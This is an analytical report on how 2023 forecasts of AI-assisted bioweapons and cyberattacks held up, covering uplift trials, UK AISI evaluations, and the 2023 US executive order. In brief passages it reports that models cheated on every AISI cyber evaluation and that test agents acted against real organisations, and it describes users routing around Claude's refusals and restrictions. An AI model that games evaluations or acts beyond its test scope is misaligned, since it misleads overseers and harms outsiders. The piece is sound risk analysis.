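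Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, but their own account supports a much weaker claim. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to cause a new pandemic, and that none of the pathogens the chatbots suggested was especially likely to cause one. They called the work a qualitative exercise, without replicated prompts or detailed records. The participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they knew what to ask about.

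The most serious weakness was that no comparison group did the task without chatbots. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the exercise, and much of what the chatbots provided was a guide to published papers, which search engines can also find. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, left open whether chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines. It suggested that chatbots might come to do so because they can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about.

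The evidence available in 2023 therefore came from a small group of people who worked together. Esvelt conceived the classroom exercise and prepared the test tubes, Casagrande took them to the White House, and Casagrande's company tested models for Anthropic. This doesn't make their concern mistaken, but their three warnings deserve less weight than three independent ones. Soice and colleagues recommended outside testing of models before release, removing the most dangerous papers from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. The US executive order of October 2023 also addressed DNA screening.

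### The first controlled trials

Two studies with comparison groups appeared in January 2024. In the first, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so they had roughly the capability that Amodei had described as incomplete and unreliable.

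Casagrande, whose company had worked on the trial, had described more worrying results to the Senate forum a month earlier. He said that the teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side, but warned that this was preliminary because there were so few teams. RAND's published results rated the viability of the whole plan, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other.

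OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then had experts score their written answers to questions about creating a biological threat. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

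These trials support Amodei's finding, since the models of 2023 gave at most a little help. Both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. They also could not test his forecast, which concerned models that did not yet exist.

### Novices at a computer

By 2025 the models were far better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems that they could do at a desk. One cohort had ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work either with or without AI, typically for a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

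Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so novices with AI did not get four times as many correct answers on every test. They outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests both groups took, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

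The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some had experience testing language models, so they were not typical users, and a few found questions from two of the tests posted online. Several of the researchers work at SecureBio, an organisation that Esvelt and Soice also belonged to. But these flaws alone can't easily explain an effect this large, which is very different from the results of January 2024.

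Despite the safeguards of the time, almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. Perhaps most strangely, models working alone often did better than novices using them. The participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or overruled good ones.

Attack-planning exercises have given less dramatic results. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used a search engine, some used a model, and some used one and then the other. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In some cases they rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological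 weapons, not for biological ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best test of the forecast was a laboratory study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled part of the work a biological attacker would have to master.

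The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to work out what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The companies' safety filters for the models were off. The trial ran from June to August 2025, at the start of the period Amodei had named.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.76). But so few people completed the tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. With groups this size, AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it.

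Other measures slightly favoured the group with AI, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on one task, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that 21 of the steps were each completed by a larger share of the AI group.

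Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The range includes a small hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, but a gain close to the fourfold one at the computer is unlikely.

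Earlier laboratory studies offer little basis for comparison with this trial. Hong and colleagues describe these studies, including one by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, as rare and either short or limited to at most ten participants.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

A correct answer is enough on a written test, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry it out, notice when it has gone wrong and work out why. Scientists call much of this skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A video can show how a skilled person does the work, which a chatbot's text cannot, and participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

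The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. On one task, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect details. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A trial of a long project can also fail to detect a benefit from AI. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 10% chance of completing the last. About 0.6% of novices will finish. If AI raises the chance to 70% on each of the first four stages and does nothing for the last, about 2.4% will finish. The success rate has nearly quadrupled, but in groups of 77 that means about two finishers with AI and one or none without it, a difference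 too small to distinguish from chance.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), disputes that practical skill is much of a barrier. It argues that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough complex chemistry to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn hard practical work alone, though he worked with chemicals rather than living organisms. A trial would still be needed to measure how many of those who try will succeed.

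The laboratory trial was harder than a real attack in some ways and easier in others. An attacker might have years, accomplices and a stronger motive than a student volunteer. But the students had an equipped laboratory, did not have to hide, and attempted only part of the work.

Casagrande had told senators that models could help a trained scientist with subjects outside that person's training. But the trial's participants were beginners, and Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with moderate or advanced skills. These trials therefore provide little evidence about people with half the necessary training, who might gain more from AI than either beginners, who cannot use the advice, or experts, who do not need it.

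### What the companies decided

AI companies had to decide what to release before such trials had produced results. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution prompted by the model's better performance on its tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, those tests included a trial in which novices using the model did notably better on a task about acquiring biological weapons, but company trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

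Anthropic distinguishes a lower threshold of danger, for help with existing chemical and biological weapons, from a higher one, for help with new ones. It lists protections against the lower danger, including real-time conversation filters, later monitoring, limits on access, and security to prevent theft of the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

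These decisions are limited evidence that the models are dangerous. Strict filters block legitimate questions from biologists, and a company would not annoy paying customers without a good reason. But the reason may be that the company can no longer show that a model is safe, which is a lower standard than showing that it is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reports that tests had clearly shown the company's 2025 models to be well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its newest models, it describes the evidence as "no longer certain".

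The same report describes five cases in which working scientists, several with links to state programmes, evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and used Claude for work that might have supported biological weapons. In one case, when Claude refused a question, the operators of a resale service sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. In another, a researcher planned experiments over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

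Anthropic did not allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is accurate only because it includes the word "possible", since the newspaper reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

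### What had come true by mid-2026

Amodei was largely right about the models' knowledge. In 2023 they could not reliably answer specialist questions. By 2025 a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving that Zhang and colleagues cite, and novices with AI could match or beat specialists on several written tests. He had expected this kind of progress within two to three years, and it took about two.

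Amodei's claim that this knowledge would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack has much less support. Almost all beginners given the best models of mid-2025, without safety filters, still failed to complete the core laboratory work, and overall they did no better than people with the internet. Even the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved trained scientists with institutional backing, whereas Amodei had warned about people who lacked such expertise.

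The second half of Amodei's forecast period is harder to judge. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and models improved greatly over the following year, so their result cannot show that the models of July 2026 were safe. Anthropic's own tests could no longer show that either. By then, Anthropic's strongest models also had the safeguards that Amodei had made a condition of his forecast, so it was even harder to tell from events what those models would have enabled without them.

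## The warning about large cyberattacks

The cyber warnings of 2023 were less dramatic than the biological one, and more of their predictions have come true. The main claims were that AI models would help people find and exploit software flaws, speed up attacks, and let less skilled people carry them out. Amodei told the Senate only that he suspected similar dangers in cybersecurity, but the US executive order of October 2023 listed finding and exploiting software flaws among the abilities that could make a model a serious security risk.

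The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* forecast that up to 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It also forecast that by 2025 AI would probably help make cyberattacks faster, more effective and larger, according to CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. British officials did not think the models of 2023 helped attackers much yet.

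The British forecast described a danger of more attacks of familiar kinds, which can mostly be countered with existing defences. A security update fixes a flaw in a program whether the attack comes from a person or an AI model, so much of the remedy lies outside AI law.

### How cyber differs from biology

Cyberattacks happen every day and victims report many of them, so a forecast about cyberattacks can be checked against evidence within months. In the year to August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 337 of them needed the centre's help and 80 were nationally significant. However, investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, because a stolen file looks the same either way.

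Defenders also use the same tools as attackers. Both start by looking for flaws, and a company that finds its own flaw first can repair it. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, written after the Bletchley summit, adds that AI can help defenders detect and sort attacks and spot malicious emails. A rule that made models refuse all of this work would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Few people have a legitimate need for help with a dangerous pathogen, so companies can block those requests while affecting fewer legitimate users.

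The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing body that Sunak announced in 2023, usually found it much easier to get past companies' safeguards on other subjects than on biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that misuse may be easier to block without losing a model's benefits when few harmless uses resemble it.

Testing is also more direct for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A tester can put a model on a simulated company network and see whether it takes over the network. Hong and colleagues' biology trial took eight weeks in a laboratory and covered only part of an attacker's work.

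Such tests were also supposed to be safe, but during a cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations in a few runs. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI had also reported in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read how a model reached its answer before trusting the score.

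### What the tests measured

AISI sorts short, self-contained cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than about a year's experience. The figure was just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

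A second measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of 2025, AISI put the horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

horizon at the start × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at eight months, a rate at which 16 minutes would grow to 45 in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at which 16 minutes would grow to 94 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

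The margin is uncertain because the test was nearly too easy for the models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. But the faster trend remains when any single model released before Mythos Preview is left out, with a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

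A real attack involves many steps in sequence, and a model that is good at each step may still lose track partway through. In 2025 AISI found that models struggled to carry out these long sequences, so it built simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The first, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

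| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

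The first two networks were weakly defended, and the model began with access to them. Zero Energy has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, calls it the institute's hardest network yet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

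Price matters as much as success rate in forecasting the scale of cyberattacks. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts.

Criminals cannot simply buy those attempts, because AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes another problem with the test: a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The models did not have to break in from outside. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network.

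Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

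In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The intruders succeeded in a small number of cases.

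Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from examining the targets' systems to sorting what the group had stolen. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

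Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that would let others check its account or look for the same intruders on their own networks. Some thought the company had exaggerated how new the attack was, since attackers have automated parts of their work with ordinary software for years. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present its model as powerful, although admitting that spies had used the model for weeks was bad publicity.

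The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work done by AI, and the few decisions left to people may have determined whether the attacks succeeded. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign is evidence for the 2023 claim about speed and scale, but not for the claim about less skilled attackers, because a state-sponsored group already has skilled staff.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

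On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company instead offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, settled part of this argument in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

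Epoch then combined about 15 cyber tests, which mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. The version Anthropic had given to defenders was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the increase, but higher spending may have too, because organisations that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws with any decent tool. One security start-up reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

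The programmers who maintain curl, widely used software for transferring data, provided a fairer test, since other AI tools had reportedly already searched their code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than the earlier tools. Other users were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers.

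These are gains for defenders, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Epoch concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

A restricted release allows some time for that work, but probably not much. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not catch up with the more recent jumps in ability as quickly. Anthropic loosened the restriction in June. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5, to selected defenders and providers of critical software, and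 made Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, generally available.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The attackers who caused the most alarm that autumn did not need a restricted model. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models to automate much of an intrusion. Its author, who said it was meant for authorised security testing, published it that summer and withdrew it in October after criminals began to use it, but copies continued to spread. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, ARTEX's users mostly ran cheap Chinese models. They stole personal information about some 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised a backup service and, through it, gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers.

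Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes the FBI as saying that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The FBI also said that people with minimal technical expertise could now run complex operations against many targets at once. That second statement is the closest official support so far for the third claim of 2023. However, it describes what Artex allows, not how many of the attackers were beginners, and states also used the tool.

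Britain's NCSC saw the same trend, reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports these findings alongside a late November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. Some online services failed, but payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the attackers appeared to have used AI. The investigation was unfinished, and the government had not named any tool. The Canadian government and the European Commission suffered separate AI-assisted attacks.

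*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 17 November that officials had linked none of the recent outages to ARTEX, to AI or to any cyberattack, though with so many attacks in the news, people could easily blame AI. Microsoft 365 had gone down on 12 November. The next day, when the FBI published its alert, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for hours. Problems at large banks and the National Security Agency followed. Technical faults explained several of the outages, but the causes of others were still unclear. In the same week, hackers put malicious code on the websites of at least 178 organisations, but officials did not attribute this attack to AI.

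### How the forecasts of 2023 held up

The British forecast was right about the kind of change AI would bring. Three years later, the NCSC made nearly the same forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), saying that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. Richard Horne, who runs the centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he attributed the rise to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale, and said AI had not "invented new ways to attack us".

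The warning was less accurate about timing. Officials expected larger and faster attacks by 2025, when the best models still failed half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. Anthropic's espionage case falls within that period, but the NCSC dates the marked rise to September 2026. Models then improved faster than experts, including those at AISI, had expected. The NCSC now tells organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

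Nobody has published a large trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers carry out cyberattacks, like the one Hong and colleagues ran for biology. AISI's tests show what a model can do by itself, which may matter more than how much it helps people if the model needs hardly any help. But someone still has to obtain a model without effective safeguards, pick a victim and turn access into money or damage.

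None of these attacks amounted to catastrophic misuse. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals or hostile states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals were already using it against hospitals and pipelines before ChatGPT was released.

The prediction most likely to prove wrong is that AI would bring no new kinds of attack. During the Zero Energy test, AISI saw the two Astra models carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen a model do before. So far, that research has produced new routes through one simulated network. Mozilla praised Mythos Preview but reported that the model had not discovered any entirely new class of flaw.

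## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 imposed duties on AI companies in response to fears of biological weapons and cyberattacks. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed a much shorter order that is voluntary and deals only with cyber risks.

### The promises of July 2023

Before issuing the order, Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which they made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

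In the commitment on testing, the companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as well as for other misuse and effects on society. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) says that many AI companies already did such testing, so the promise probably required little new work.

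Amodei testified about biological weapons four days later, so his testimony cannot explain the wording, but officials had already heard similar warnings. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reports that in April Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told lawmakers that using large models to develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons" and disinformation posed grave risks.

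Eight more companies made voluntary commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the think tank CNAS, had already argued in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the earlier commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules.

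### The definition of a dangerous model

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) reserved its strictest provisions for dual-use foundation models. Such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

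- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

All three examples in the definition match warnings from that year. The example about weapons concerns non-experts, the people Amodei thought AI would help most. The example about human control describes a model that hides what it is doing, which is much narrower than the pause letter's fears of AI replacing humanity, and the definition does not mention extinction.

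A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, since users can often get round safeguards or remove them. But the definition was hard to apply, because an official would have had to show that a model substantially lowered the barrier to making a weapon, and in 2023 nobody had run a trial that could show this. The White House therefore based the reporting rules on computing power, which was easier to measure.

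### Compulsory reports and compute thresholds

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. Companies would have to disclose their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected the training and the parameters from intruders, and the results of red-team tests.

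NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run to see whether a model could help non-state groups with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Biden's order required neither the testing before release that Amodei had asked for nor the licences that Altman wanted. A company that had not tested its model had no results to report, and the order gave the government no power to block a release.

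The Commerce Department could set its own technical conditions for reporting. In the meantime, the duty covered

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second.

A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold for models in

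10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

At a more realistic 40% of its top speed, the cluster would take about 29 days. It would need about 100,000 H100 chips. At top speed, it would reach the threshold for biological models in just under 17 minutes.

The general threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. Training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, took only about 40% of that number, and the EU later set a threshold ten times lower.

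The order set the threshold for models trained mainly on genetic data a thousand times lower than the general one, which is hard to explain without a fear of engineered pathogens. A wish to spare small companies paperwork would not account for the difference. The lower threshold is the clearest sign that the biological warning influenced the order, though the drafting was untidy. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on "broad data" with at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained mainly on DNA hardly meets the first condition and may not meet the second, so its developer could have disputed whether the definition covered it.

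### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Someone without chips can rent them, so Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. The rules would require these companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, this meant any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

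Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in.

Fear of AI-assisted attacks only partly explains Biden's rules. They relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks and built on an order about the misuse of cloud services that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, so concern about anonymous cloud customers began before ChatGPT. Biden added reports on who was training large AI models.

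### Biological weapons and DNA orders

A separate part of the order dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and to recommend rules for the models concerned. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study biological risks, including whether government data on pathogens could be used to train a dangerous model. Other agencies had to review the data they published for anything that might help someone develop CBRN weapons.

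The order's most practical measure against biological weapons concerned synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories, so someone who knows a pathogen's genetic sequence might be able to buy its DNA in pieces. A company can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking the customer's identity.

Biden's order used federal research funding to encourage DNA companies to screen, without making screening compulsory. It gave the White House science office 180 days to write standards, and agencies that funded biological research another 180 days to require grant holders to buy only from companies that followed them. The Department of Homeland Security would test whether the screening worked. Most companies would have a strong reason to comply because a large share of customers depended on federal grants, but buyers with private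 money could still buy from companies that did not comply.

Screening DNA orders is useful even if chatbots give attackers no help, because an attacker needs the same DNA whether they learned the sequence in a library or from GPT-4. Esvelt had used his test tubes to show officials that ordinary suppliers would sell worrying ingredients. Soice and colleagues had recommended universal screening that summer, and the White House told its science office to draw on existing government guidance.

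### The rest of the order

Most of the order did not concern cyberattacks or biological weapons. Safety and security was one of its eight guiding principles, alongside innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The section on safety and security took up about nine pages, and the next three sections, on innovation, workers and civil rights, took up about ten in total.

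Biden asked the Labor Department to write advice for employers on job losses, surveillance and pay. The attorney general had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. Other officials had to write guidance on tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors and automated decisions about welfare benefits. The order also included instructions on visas for skilled immigrants, patents, health care and grants for small businesses. Even the section on safety and security covered the labelling of AI-generated content and ways to stop AI tools from producing sexual images of children.

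The order's breadth is evidence against the argument that talk of catastrophe pushed present harms off the agenda. Many of its provisions continued the work of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the order cites. But the provisions on civil rights and work had less force. Biden mostly asked agencies for reports, guidance and better enforcement of existing law in those areas, whereas he imposed a new duty on developers of the largest models.

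### RAND's part in the drafting

In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand details of RAND's role. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security.

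Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six policies that Alstott (2023) had recommended to a Senate subcommittee on RAND's behalf in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. This overlap is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because Alstott testified on 19 September, a week after the White House said it was preparing the order, and may have been recommending in public what officials had already decided.

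The relationship became more controversial because the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies". But Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Matheny, who headed RAND while it helped write rules for AI companies, was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

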